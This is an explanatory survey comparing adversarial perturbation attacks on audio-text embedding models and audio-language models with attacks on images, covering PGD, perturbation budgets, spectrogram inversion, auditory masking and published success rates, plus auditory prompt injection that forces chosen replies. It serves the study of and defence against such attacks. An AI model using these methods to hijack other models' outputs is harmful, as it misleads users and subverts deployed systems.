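# Adversarial attacks on audio-language models, compared with attacks on images

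## How audio-text models work and what an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, or one the attacker chose. Researchers first studied these changes in images, where faint alterations to the pixels can switch a model's answer from one object to another while a person sees no difference. Similarly, an attacker who adds faint, computed noise to a recording of a barking dog may get a model to label the recording as rain, caption it wrongly, draw an unrelated picture from it, or reply with a sentence the attacker wrote in advance. The original recording is called the carrier clip.

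Much of the research uses the same two models and the same two datasets. ImageBind (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023), a model from Meta, turns six kinds of input, including images, text and sound, into comparable vectors. AudioCLIP (Guzhov, Raue and colleagues, 2021) adds sound to CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. Google's AudioSet contains about two million ten-second clips from YouTube videos, with human labels for the sounds in them. For AudioCaps, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to caption about 46,000 of these clips.

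### From a bark to a vector

A two-second recording of a barking dog is a list of numbers, each giving the level of the microphone's signal at one instant. At 16,000 samples a second, the rate ImageBind uses, the list has 32,000 entries.

ImageBind first converts this waveform into a mel spectrogram, a grid of sound energy by time and frequency band. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly matching human hearing. It slides a 25-millisecond window along the clip in 10-millisecond steps, measures the energy in each of 128 bands and takes the logarithm. Every second of sound yields 100 columns, so the two-second clip becomes a grid of 128 by 200, or 25,600 cells. Each bark appears as a short burst of energy across many bands, while steady rain would fill the grid more evenly.

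The grid looks like a black-and-white picture, and Girdhar and colleagues treat it as one. Their audio encoder, the part of the model that turns a clip into a vector, is a type of transformer that other researchers designed for images. It takes in the grid as overlapping squares of 16 by 16 cells and outputs a single vector, the embedding. Embeddings in AudioCLIP have 1,024 numbers. An embedding's meaning depends on its direction compared with the directions of others, so no single number needs to stand for "dog".

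Text goes through an encoder of its own and comes out as a vector of the same length, so a program can compare a sound with a sentence. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Researchers in this field also call it the alignment of two embeddings, a usage unrelated to the values of AI systems. In an invented example with three numbers per vector, the embedding of the bark is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

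| Text | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the bark |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog barking" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| "a siren" | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 |
| "rain" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

All these vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products. For the first text, this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

Contrastive training is what puts matching inputs close together. The training program takes a batch of matching pairs, treats every other combination within the batch as a mismatch, and adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of the matches and lower that of the rest. For one clip with similarity s₁ to its own partner and s₂, s₃ and so on to the others, the loss is

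L = −log [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + exp(s₃/τ) + …) ]

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply differences in similarity count. With τ = 0.2, the three similarities in the table give the dog caption 88% of the total and a loss of 0.13. An untrained model that found all three texts equally similar would give it a third, with a loss of 1.10. Training pushes the second state towards the first, over millions of pairs.

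Guzhov and colleagues trained AudioCLIP directly on sound paired with text, using AudioSet's class names as the text. For ImageBind, Girdhar and colleagues paired images with text and images with sound, but never sound with text. Sound and text still ended up close together because both sit close to the same images, an effect Girdhar and colleagues call emergent alignment. It works about as well as direct training on ordinary clips. When choosing among the 50 classes of ESC-50, a test set of everyday sounds, ImageBind was right 66.9% of the time, and AudioCLIP was right 69.4% of the time in Guzhov and colleagues' own test. The figure of 0.96 in the example is generous, though. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) describes the closeness of truly matching inputs in such models as relatively weak, so a perturbed clip can come closer to a false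 caption than an unaltered clip comes to its true one.

### Four outputs to attack

The simplest output is a label. In zero-shot classification, a user lists classes that the model was not specifically trained on, the text encoder turns each class name into an embedding, and the program picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the audio clip's embedding. UrbanSound8K, a dataset of city noises, has ten classes, including "dog bark", "siren" and "gun shot". An attacker tries to alter a recording of a dog bark so that its embedding is most similar to that of one of the other nine classes.

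Retrieval uses the same comparison to search a larger collection for the caption closest to a clip, or the clip closest to a caption. Models make many mistakes at this even without an attack. When Girdhar and colleagues searched 796 AudioCaps test clips by caption, ImageBind ranked the right clip first in 9.3% of searches and in the top ten in 42.3%. A wrong result after an attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack worked. To show that it did, the attacker has to make the model return a particular wrong result.

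Embeddings can also feed a generator. Girdhar and colleagues gave ImageBind's sound embeddings to their own copy of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, in place of the text embeddings it was designed for. Without further training, it produced pictures that matched the sounds. PandaGPT similarly gives the embedding to a language model, which writes text about it. Measuring an attack on a generator requires checking the generator's output because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a perturbed input may be close to its target in the embedding space while the generated picture shows something else.

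The last output is the free reply of an audio-language model, a language model that takes in sound through an audio encoder or tokenizer and answers in text or speech. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these models by how they take in sound. Some convert it into discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary; others pass on continuous features, which an adapter maps into the space of the text embeddings; a hybrid type does both. The user adds a spoken or typed question. The model then builds its reply token by token from the sound, the question and the tokens it has already produced, rather than choosing from a list of candidate answers. To make the model produce a chosen sentence, an attacker has to make each token of that sentence likely in turn.

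### Computing the perturbation

If x is the carrier clip and δ is the perturbation, the model receives x + δ. The attacker changes each value by at most ε, the perturbation budget, so |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. The values are pixels in an image, and in sound they may be waveform samples or spectrogram cells.

Within that limit the attacker looks for the δ that best serves the aim. A targeted attack aims at one chosen output, an untargeted attack at any wrong one. For a targeted attack on a shared embedding space, Zhang and colleagues minimise

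L(δ) = 1 − cos( E(x + δ), E(y) )

where y is the chosen text, image or sound and E stands for the encoder that suits each input. They do so with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, which repeats one update many times:

δ ← Π( δ − α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L shows, for every sample in the clip, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss. The program moves all of the clip's thousands of samples at once, each by the same small step α in the direction that helps. The projection Π then limits each sample's total change to the budget. For example, if a sample starts at 0.200, the budget is 0.005 and the step is 0.001, five upward steps take the sample to 0.205. A sixth would take it to 0.206, so the projection returns it to 0.205.

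In the three-number example, an attacker who wants "rain" starts with a similarity of 0.36 and so a loss of 0.64. If the updates change the clip's embedding from (0.8, 0.6, 0) to (0, 0.8, 0.6), the similarity to "rain" rises to 0.96 and the similarity to "a dog barking" falls to 0.64, so the program wrongly picks "rain". An untargeted attack would succeed with any change that took "a dog barking" out of first place.

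In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the main argument for treating PGD as the standard. They described the untargeted version, which raises the loss for the correct answer instead of lowering the loss for a chosen one. For each of five test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The images were small pictures of digits and objects, so the experiment supports PGD on sound only indirectly.

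All of this assumes the attacker can compute gradients, which requires the model's weights. Researchers call this white-box access, and it is realistic when a developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with ImageBind. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and may not be able to see the model's outputs either. An attacker who can see the outputs can send in many slightly different clips and keep the changes that help. Otherwise, the attacker computes the perturbation on a similar open model and hopes it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed one. Zhang and colleagues also combine the two methods by starting the search on the closed model from a perturbation made on open ones.

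The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. What counts as a high rate depends on the task, because a random guess matches a chosen class out of ten about 10% of the time but almost never matches a chosen sentence.

### From images to speech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, trace adversarial examples for neural networks to work on images by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then introduced the fast gradient sign method, which amounts to PGD with a single step as large as the whole budget. They took its success as a sign that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so tiny changes to every pixel add up to a large change in the output. By 2017, researchers had also found single perturbations that make a network misclassify almost any image, and others had made adversarial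 images that still worked when viewed through a camera.

Targeted attacks on speech recognition lagged behind those on images. Houdini, the best of them before 2018, could only shift a transcript towards phrases that sounded similar, and its inventors concluded that speech systems were much harder to attack in this way than visual ones. Carlini and Wagner overturned that conclusion by attacking Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, with full access to its weights. They tried ten wrong target phrases for each of 100 recordings, and every attempt produced a transcript that matched the target exactly. The noise averaged −31 decibels relative to the recording, so its peak was about a thirty-fifth of the recording's peak. They also made the network transcribe classical music as speech, using louder noise at −20 decibels, and transcribe speech as nothing at all, using noise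 below −45 decibels. Two of their findings suggest that results from images do not simply carry over to audio. The single-step method could cause errors but could not produce a chosen phrase, which they attributed to the non-linearity of the frequency transform and the recurrent network. The perturbations also stopped working once someone played the clip through a loudspeaker and recorded it again.

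Their result concerns transcripts, not descriptions of a scene, though it is often the first one people cite to claim that sound is as open to attack as images. When Kim and colleagues collected the AudioCaps captions, they told the writers to "Ignore speech semantics" and screened out workers who transcribed instead of describing. One of their example captions mentions a muffled rumble, a man and a woman talking, and a distant siren, but not what the two say. An attacker could change every word of that conversation in a transcript, and the caption would still be true.

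The computation also differs. DeepSpeech gives a probability for each character in each fiftieth of a second, so the attacker can work on each letter of the target phrase at a particular place in the clip. An embedding represents the whole clip as one vector. To make a bark count as rain, the attacker has to shift that vector while leaving the bark in the recording nearly unchanged. But the attacker may need less precision, since the nearest label or a loose paraphrase is often enough. Untargeted errors also matter more. Carlini and Wagner remark that a misspelt word in a transcript does little for an attacker, whereas a monitoring system that gives a gunshot any other label has failed.

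Chen and colleagues consider a third-party attacker who supplies an audio file but neither sees nor controls what the user will ask about it. The same perturbation therefore has to work for many possible questions. They argue that steering an open-ended reply under these conditions is not a straightforward extension of older attacks on speech recognition and sound classification. Jailbreaks are a separate problem, in which the attacker is usually the user and wants forbidden answers.

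The long record of attacks on images and the perfect success rate against DeepSpeech don't establish how well attacks work on models that label, caption, illustrate or discuss sound. How reliably can an attacker get the same control through sound as through images, and how much audible change, computation and access to the model does this require?

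## What is perturbed and how large the change is, in sound and in images

Published budgets for attacks on sound and images are difficult to compare because the same number can limit different quantities. A budget of 0.05 may limit the brightness of a pixel, the energy in a spectrogram cell or the level of a waveform sample, and the resulting changes differ greatly in size. Zhang and colleagues attacked images with budgets of 1/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and sounds with budgets of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. As decimals, the image budgets run from about 0.004 to 0.125, so the two ranges overlap numerically. Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, used the same two lists to test CrossFire, an attack that first converts the target text into an image or a sound.

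### Converting the budgets

An ordinary colour image holds three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Programs usually divide these numbers by 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each one move by up to 16 steps, for example from 128 to anywhere between 112 and 144. Zhang and colleagues call 16/255 the standard bound in the literature. ImageBind then normalises the image by subtracting an average and dividing by about 0.27, with slightly different constants for each colour. The same budget applied after normalisation would allow only about four steps. Zhang and colleagues write of a "maximum pixel perturbation", which suggests that their budget applies to the pixel values before normalisation.

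ImageBind normalises sound as well. It computes the mel spectrogram with a function from torchaudio, the audio library of the PyTorch framework. PyTorch's *Source code for torchaudio.compliance.kaldi* shows that each cell holds the natural logarithm of a band's energy. ImageBind then adds 4.268 to every cell and divides by 9.138. Engineers usually give sound levels in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a tenfold change in energy, and one unit of natural logarithm equals 10/ln 10, or 4.343 dB. Therefore

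1 normalised unit = 9.138 × 4.343 dB ≈ 39.7 dB

A budget of 0.01 therefore lets each cell become up to 0.4 dB louder or quieter. The limit is 2 dB at a budget of 0.05 and almost 20 dB at 0.5, which is roughly a hundredfold change in energy.

Zhang and colleagues describe decibel levels as the audio counterpart of pixels, but they don't state whether the budget applies before or after the division by 9.138. If it applies before, every figure is about nine times smaller, and a budget of 0.01 is only 0.04 dB. ImageBind's loading function normalises the grid before returning it, so an attacker who perturbs its output perturbs normalised cells. Zhang and colleagues describe their code as lightly adapted from ImageBind's, so the larger figures are more likely.

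For AudioCLIP, the same five numbers limit the change to waveform samples, so their meaning depends on the range of those samples. Audio software represents samples either as fractions from −1 to 1 or as whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, the range of a 16-bit file. LAION's example code for CLAP, another model that matches sound with text, converts between the two. With fractions, a perturbation that reaches 0.005 peaks 46 dB below full scale, the loudest level the file can hold. With whole numbers, it would peak 136 dB below full scale, at 1/200 of the smallest step a 16-bit file can store.

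How loud a perturbation is depends on the scale of the samples as well as the numerical budget. A code notebook titled *adversarial audio examples* attacks a classifier of spoken digits with a budget of 0.2, declares a sample range of −32,768 to 32,767 and reports almost no audible difference. If the samples really span that range, the perturbation is a fifth of the smallest step the file can store and is inaudible. If the library that loaded the file had already scaled the samples to fractions between −1 and 1, the noise could peak only 14 dB below full scale.

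Zhang and colleagues write only that they gave AudioCLIP "time series data of the same structure" as its developers had used. Their attack nearly always succeeded at 0.005. If the samples were integers, that would be a two-hundredth of a storage step, and it's hard to believe that so small a change would be enough. The table therefore assumes the fractional range, which is more plausible.

| Printed budget | ImageBind cell, budget after normalisation | ImageBind cell, budget before normalisation | AudioCLIP waveform, peak relative to full scale |
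|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | ±0.2 dB | ±0.02 dB | −46 dB |
| 0.01 | ±0.4 dB | ±0.04 dB | −40 dB |
| 0.05 | ±2.0 dB | ±0.2 dB | −26 dB |
| 0.1 | ±4.0 dB | ±0.4 dB | −20 dB |
| 0.5 | ±19.8 dB | ±2.2 dB | −6 dB |

The ImageBind columns give the change in a cell's own level, whereas the AudioCLIP column gives the level of the added noise, whatever the carrier clip contains. As a rough conversion, raising a cell by 0.4 dB requires adding a sound with at least 4.7% of the amplitude already there, which is 27 dB below the carrier in that cell. Raising it by 2 dB requires at least 26% of the amplitude, which is 12 dB below. The waveform noise at 0.05 is at most 26 dB below the carrier's peak, and it is that far below only if the carrier is as loud as the file allows.

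An attack that uses the full budget of 0.05 against either embedding model is probably louder than Carlini and Wagner's noise against DeepSpeech, which was at −31 dB. They compared peaks over whole clips, so the comparison with single cells is only approximate. For images, a change of 16/255 is 24 dB below the full pixel range, which puts it between the waveform budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 numerically, though not necessarily in how noticeable it is.

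Dou and colleagues tested CrossFire on AudioCaps clips with both ImageBind and AudioCLIP. At every budget, they reported figures for the two encoders that were identical to two decimal places, both for alignment and for the share of generated images that matched the target. Zhang and colleagues found very different results for the two encoders at the smallest budget, as one would expect if 0.005 limits changes to decibel-like cells for ImageBind and to waveform samples for AudioCLIP. Perhaps Dou and colleagues gave both encoders the same kind of input, or perhaps one of their tables contains a mistake. Until the cause is known, Dou and colleagues' AudioCLIP figures are weak evidence about waveform attacks.

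### Turning a perturbed spectrogram back into sound

Attacking AudioCLIP's waveform produces a playable clip, while attacking ImageBind's spectrogram produces a grid of numbers. An application built on ImageBind would normally accept a sound file and compute the grid itself. The attacker therefore needs a recording whose spectrogram matches the altered grid, and there may not be one.

Some cells in the grid hold the same value whatever the recording. A two-second clip yields 198 complete windows, and ImageBind fills the other six of the grid's 204 columns, or 768 cells, with a constant. The fourth-lowest of the 128 frequency bands is also empty. It covers only about 63 to 93 Hz, which falls between two neighboring frequencies that the transform measures, 62.5 and 93.75 Hz. The band's remaining 198 cells always hold the function's minimum value. An attack that updates every cell also changes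 these fixed cells, which make up 3.7% of the grid.

The remaining cells depend on one another. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 25 milliseconds of sound, so changing one sample usually affects two or three columns. Neighbouring frequency bands also overlap. The lowest are only about 14 Hz apart, but a window this short spreads a pure tone over roughly 160 Hz, so a steady hum at 100 Hz shows up in about ten bands. PGD on the grid doesn't account for these overlaps. It may raise one cell by 2 dB and lower the next by 2 dB, a pattern that real sound may be unable to produce.

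The function also discards phase, the position of each wave within its cycle. Turning a waveform upside down changes every non-zero sample but leaves the spectrogram the same. To turn a spectrogram back into sound, a program has to spread the energy of 128 bands over 256 frequencies, choose a phase for each frequency, and make the overlapping windows consistent. The Griffin-Lim algorithm, a common method for recovering phase, alternates between waveform and spectrogram until the two reasonably match.

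The reconstructed clip is only an approximation, so when ImageBind recomputes the spectrogram from it, errors of a decibel or two could overwhelm a perturbation of 0.4 dB. These errors might matter less at a budget of 0.5, where the perturbation is much larger, but listeners would also be more likely to notice it. The loss of phase does not prove that a match is impossible, because a two-second clip has 32,000 samples, more than the 25,146 cells that sound can alter.

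An attacker can avoid the conversion by perturbing the waveform from the start. Each step in the torchaudio function has a usable gradient, so the attacker can compute how every sample affects the final embedding, as Carlini and Wagner did for a different speech model. Each update then takes somewhat more computation. But the function replaces any energy below a tiny minimum with that minimum, so a small change to a silent passage may have no effect and give the attacker no gradient to follow.

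Zhang and colleagues don't report a waveform attack of this kind on ImageBind, nor do they report converting their altered spectrograms into sound. Dou and colleagues ran perturbed AudioCaps clips through a program that removes noise from audio, which would seem to require playable clips, but they don't explain how they obtained them. Both groups' ImageBind results establish that small changes to the encoder's input can control its embedding. Whether an attacker could get the same control by sending someone a sound file remains open. Zhang and colleagues' AudioCLIP results come closer to showing that this is possible, because they perturbed the waveform itself.

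Images have a milder version of this problem. An attacker can save a perturbed image as an ordinary file, but the file stores pixel values in whole steps of 1/255, so rounding removes any fraction of a step that PGD chose. At a budget of 1/255, each value can only stay the same or move by one step. Rounding matters much less at 16/255, where each value has 33 possible positions. In their instructions for transfer tests on images, Zhang and colleagues have the user save the perturbed images as numerical arrays, which can keep the fractions.

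### What people hear and see

Zhang and colleagues define an adversarial illusion as an input that seems similar to the original to a human but has an embedding close to the attacker's target. They say their perturbed recordings sound similar to the originals, but they report no listening test. Dou and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible but also report no measure of audibility with their results. Both groups rely only on the perturbation budget to keep the change unnoticeable.

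Whether people notice a change depends heavily on what surrounds it. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies hard to hear, during it and for a short time before and after. MP3 compression relies on this effect, called auditory masking, to discard detail that listeners would not hear. If a dog's barks in a recording peak at an amplitude of 0.5 and the background between them stays around 0.002, waveform noise at 0.005 is 40 dB below the barks, which may well hide it. But it is 8 dB above the background, where it would probably be audible as a hiss.

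A budget on spectrogram cells, by contrast, limits the change relative to the energy already in each cell, so a 2 dB change to the faint background leaves it faint, and the largest additions fall where the carrier is loud enough to help mask them. At equal overall noise, such a perturbation might be harder to hear than one on the waveform. People can typically just detect a change of about 1 dB in the level of a steady sound, but that threshold is a poor guide to whether they would hear thousands of cells changing independently every 10 milliseconds, some up and some down.

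The usual single number for a sound is the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 10 log₁₀( Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ² )

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the total energy of the carrier clip, x, with that of the perturbation, δ. Unlike a fixed limit on the size of δ, it depends on the carrier, so the same perturbation gives a lower ratio in a quieter clip. It doesn't depend on when the noise occurs. In a recording of a dog barking, noise concentrated during the barks and noise spread through the pauses can have the same ratio but sound quite different.

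Two studies of speech recognition included masking in the attack itself and then tested the results on people. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used a model of human hearing to keep their changes below the thresholds of perception. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. Their listeners understood the original speech as well as before and did not hear the hidden text. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, added a penalty to the attacker's loss for any noise that rose above the masking threshold:

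penalty = average over frequencies k of max( 0, p(k) − θ(k) )

where p(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k and θ(k) is the level below which the carrier masks it. Noise below the threshold costs nothing, so the optimisation can put as much there as it needs. Their human study supported the claim that the perturbations were effectively imperceptible. Both studies aimed at transcripts, and the effect of such a penalty on attacks against ImageBind or AudioCLIP is unknown. It might lower their success, or it might allow more total noise at the same audibility.

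Similarly, noise in an image is easier to miss in grass than in a clear sky. Researchers often measure how visible a change is with SSIM (structural similarity), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of two images, or with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares a trained neural network's responses to them. LPIPS generally matches human judgements more closely than pixel differences do, but an attacker may be able to fool its network as well. Zhang and colleagues mention work on attack-resistant versions of such measures, but argue that these still capture similarity of meaning only to the extent that the images belong to the same class.

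They also show that no single budget separates harmless changes from serious ones. One image looks much the same after a change larger than 0.3, while another looks clearly different after a smaller change. The examples in sound are more extreme. Inverting a waveform changes its loudest sample by twice that sample's value, far more than most of the budgets allow, yet listeners ordinarily hear no difference. Halving the volume changes a sample of 0.8 by 0.4 and leaves the recording recognisable, whereas a hiss at 0.005 can spoil a quiet recording.

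### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Comparisons between attacks on sound and images should, above all, match how noticeable the changes are. Researchers could give people an original and its perturbed copy in random order and ask which was altered. A person who can't tell will be right about half the time. The researchers would raise the limits on the image and sound perturbations separately until people were right in, say, 75% of trials, then compare attack success at those levels. This is a strict test, since the victim of a real attack usually has no original to compare with. A second group could judge whether anything seemed wrong with single clips and images.

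Both attacks should also produce an ordinary file that the victim's software opens and processes itself. For images, this mostly means rounding pixel values to whole steps. For ImageBind's audio encoder, it means either perturbing the waveform or converting the perturbed spectrogram back to sound. The attempt should count as a failure if the embedding recomputed from that file no longer matches the target.

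The number of values the attacker can change matters because the effects of many small changes add up. ImageBind's image input has 224 × 224 × 3 values, or 150,528. Its sound input, three two-second clips from each recording, has 78,336, about half as many. Zhang and colleagues found thermal images harder to attack than colour ones at equal budgets, and suggested that one possible reason is that thermal images have one channel instead of three. If they are right, some of the gap between images and sound could come from the size of the input rather than from differences between hearing and vision. Results for images of several sizes and recordings of several lengths would help to separate these two explanations.

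The attacks being compared should also receive equal effort. Zhang and colleagues ran 7,500 updates for both images and sounds, so their comparison is even in that respect. Dou and colleagues ran 3,000 updates with a fixed step of 0.01, which is larger than their smallest budgets of 1/255 and 0.005. At these budgets, each step takes a value past the limit and the projection returns it to the limit, so every value with a non-zero gradient ends up at one of the two extremes. CrossFire's low success at these budgets may partly reflect this coarse search, and a smaller step might have done better with the same amount of noise.

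## Matching a clip to a chosen text in a shared embedding space

Zhang and colleagues' work on adversarial illusions won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, in August 2024. They ran the same attack on images and sounds, against the same two encoders. This is the closest any experiment on shared embedding spaces comes to a like-for-like comparison of the two, though the models date from 2023 or earlier.

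### Why the attack ignores the later task

The attacker picks a text, such as "a classical concert", and computes its embedding once. PGD then alters the carrier clip, perhaps a dog barking, to reduce one minus the cosine similarity between the clip's embedding and the text's. ImageBind and AudioCLIP were trained with dot products, which depend on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Zhang and colleagues switched to the cosine because ImageBind scales its sound and text vectors differently. With a dot product, an attacker might reduce the loss just by lengthening the clip's vector, without turning it towards the text's.

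This loss involves only the encoder. An application built on a shared embedding space first turns the input into a vector, and a second program then labels, searches or generates from that vector alone. If the perturbed bark has almost the same vector as "a classical concert", the second program has no way to recover the original sound. The target can even be a type of input the application doesn't accept. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility program that describes pictures aloud. An attacker could perturb a picture to match any sentence, even though the program has no text input.

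Tasks differ in how close the match has to be. A modest similarity can be enough to fool a classifier, because it picks the nearest label, but a generator needs a closer match. In one test on images, Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind using only its outputs and stopped each search once the image received the target label. The average similarity to the target was 0.26, and 98% of the images received the target label, but a classifier did not rank the target first for any of the pictures generated from them. Longer searches raised the similarity to 0.37, and the classifier then ranked the target first for 38% of the generated pictures.

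In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) measured how much embedding similarity an attack needs to control a generator's output. With full access to ImageBind, they ran the attack on images until the generated picture first matched the target. The similarity at that point averaged 0.52, and was at most 0.8 in about 98% of the successful attacks. A perturbation that fools a classifier may therefore leave the similarity well below the level needed to control a generator.

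### Success with full access to the model

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random items from each of four datasets: AudioSet, AudioCaps, ImageNet (labelled photographs) and LLVIP (ordinary and thermal images of street scenes). They shuffled the texts of the first three, so that each photograph or clip had a random label or caption as its target. For example, the attacker might have to alter a recording of a bark to match the label "accordion". Hitting a set target is harder than causing any error, and assigning targets at random prevents the attacker from choosing easy pairs.

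The attack succeeds if the target is the nearest label to the clip for AudioSet, or the nearest caption for AudioCaps, where the clip is the search query. The percentages below are these top-1 success rates.

| Input and task | Budget | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, nearest label (ImageNet) | none | 0% | 1% |
| | 1/255 | 93% | 90% |
| | 4/255 to 32/255 | 100% | 100% |
| Sounds, nearest label (AudioSet) | none | 1% | 0% |
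| | 0.005 | 13% | 93% |
| | 0.01 | 67% | 98% |
| | 0.05 to 0.5 | 100% | 99% |
| Sounds, nearest caption (AudioCaps) | none | 0% | 0% |
| | 0.005 | 1% | 90% |
| | 0.01 | 48% | 95% |
| | 0.05 to 0.5 | 99% | 99% |

At audio budgets of 0.05 and above, an attacker can match a sound to the chosen text as reliably as a photograph. Below that, sound falls far behind on ImageBind. At 0.005, only 13 of 100 AudioSet clips and one of 100 AudioCaps clips reached their targets, while image attacks succeeded 93% of the time at their smallest budget. This gap can't be a general property of sound, because AudioCLIP doesn't show it. Attacks on AudioCLIP succeeded 93% and 90% of the time on sound at 0.005, and 90% of the time on photographs at 1/255. The gap seems to come from how ImageBind handles sound, or from its audio budget, which limits changes to spectrogram cells rather than waveform samples.

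With a sample of only 100 items, the 67% figure is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 75%, and the difference between 99% and 100% is a single clip. But sampling error is far too small to explain the gap between 13% and 93%.

The attack also needs little computing power. In the instructions for their code, Zhang and colleagues write that each set of audio results takes about 32 hours to compute, and they ran these attacks on a single NVIDIA 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card from 2018. They add that fewer than 50 of the 7,500 updates are enough to fool most models, and warn that numerical instability may make their exact figures impossible to reproduce.

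### How close the false match comes

A success rate only records whether the target ranked first, while the similarities show how far the attack moved the embedding. In the next table, "true pairs" are unaltered inputs with their own labels or captions, and the other columns give the average similarity to the attacker's target.

| Input and encoder | True pairs | No perturbation | 1/255 or 0.005 | 16/255 or 0.05 | 32/255 or 0.5 |
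|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ImageBind | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Photographs, AudioCLIP | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| AudioSet, ImageBind | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| AudioSet, AudioCLIP | not reported | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| AudioCaps, ImageBind | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| AudioCaps, AudioCLIP | not reported | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
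| Thermal images, ImageBind | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Zhang and colleagues write that in each of their experiments they could bring a perturbed input far closer to its target than the target's true counterpart is. This holds only when the perturbation budget is large enough. On ImageBind, with a budget of 0.05, an AudioSet clip comes about seven times as close to its false label as unaltered clips are to their true ones. With a budget of 0.005, perturbed AudioSet clips only match the closeness of true pairs, and perturbed AudioCaps clips fall short of it.

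A clip can also miss its target when its similarity to the target is higher than the average for true pairs. At a budget of 0.01, the AudioCaps clips reached an average similarity of 0.33 on ImageBind, 1.5 times the average for true pairs, yet 52 of the 100 missed their targets. The similarities varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.12. A clip also misses if it is closer to another text, so a similarity of 0.33 to the target isn't enough if the clip has 0.35 to its own caption. The loss increases similarity to the target but doesn't reduce similarity to other texts. Zhang and colleagues did include other labels in the loss when they attacked images without access to the weights. A similar term might help at small audio budgets, but they don't report trying it there.

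On AudioCLIP, a hundredfold increase in the budget raises the similarity of AudioSet clips to their targets only from 0.34 to 0.41, while photographs reach 0.81 on the same model. The target is still the closest label for 99 clips in 100. Zhang and colleagues give no similarity or accuracy for unaltered clips on AudioCLIP, so it is unclear whether 0.41 is high for that model. An audio attack that nearly always produces the target label on AudioCLIP might work less well against a generator that requires a closer match.

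ImageBind is also much worse at labelling clean sounds than clean photographs. It put the true label first for 67% of the photographs but only 23% of the AudioSet clips, and the true caption first for 13% of the AudioCaps clips. At a budget of 0.05, an attacker gets a chosen false label from ImageBind more than four times as often as an honest user gets the true one. The low accuracy on clean sounds limits the practical harm, because few people would rely on a sound labeller that is wrong this often.

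### Thermal images

Thermal images help separate sound from other possible causes of the gap at small budgets. Their alignment with text in ImageBind is emergent, as it is for sounds. Zhang and colleagues cropped the LLVIP images to show either a person or a piece of street, and ImageBind chose between those two labels. The attack always targeted the wrong label, which ImageBind picked for 32% of unaltered images. The attack raised this to 39% at 1/255, 87% at 4/255, and 100% from 8/255 upwards.

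Attacks on photographs succeeded sooner and brought the images much closer to their targets. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that thermal images are less susceptible either because their single channel gives the attacker fewer values to change or because they start out less similar to the target text (0.05 against 0.09).

The paper's audio results suggest that a low starting similarity is not a general explanation. AudioSet clips start at 0.01, lower than thermal images, yet reach 0.91 at the largest budget. The conjecture about input size fits better, since sound inputs are intermediate in size and their final similarities of 0.91 and 0.96 lie between those for thermal images and photographs. This is weak evidence, though, because it compares only three kinds of input, under budgets that don't match.

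Thermal labels are also easy to flip with a small change in the embedding, because the true label's similarity exceeds the false one's by only about 0.02 on average. A similarity of 0.28 was enough to flip every image, which with two labels means an accuracy of zero. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) reports that ImageBind still classified 15.4% of thermal images correctly at 8/255. A weaker search for the perturbation in that paper could explain the difference.

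### Generated pictures and text

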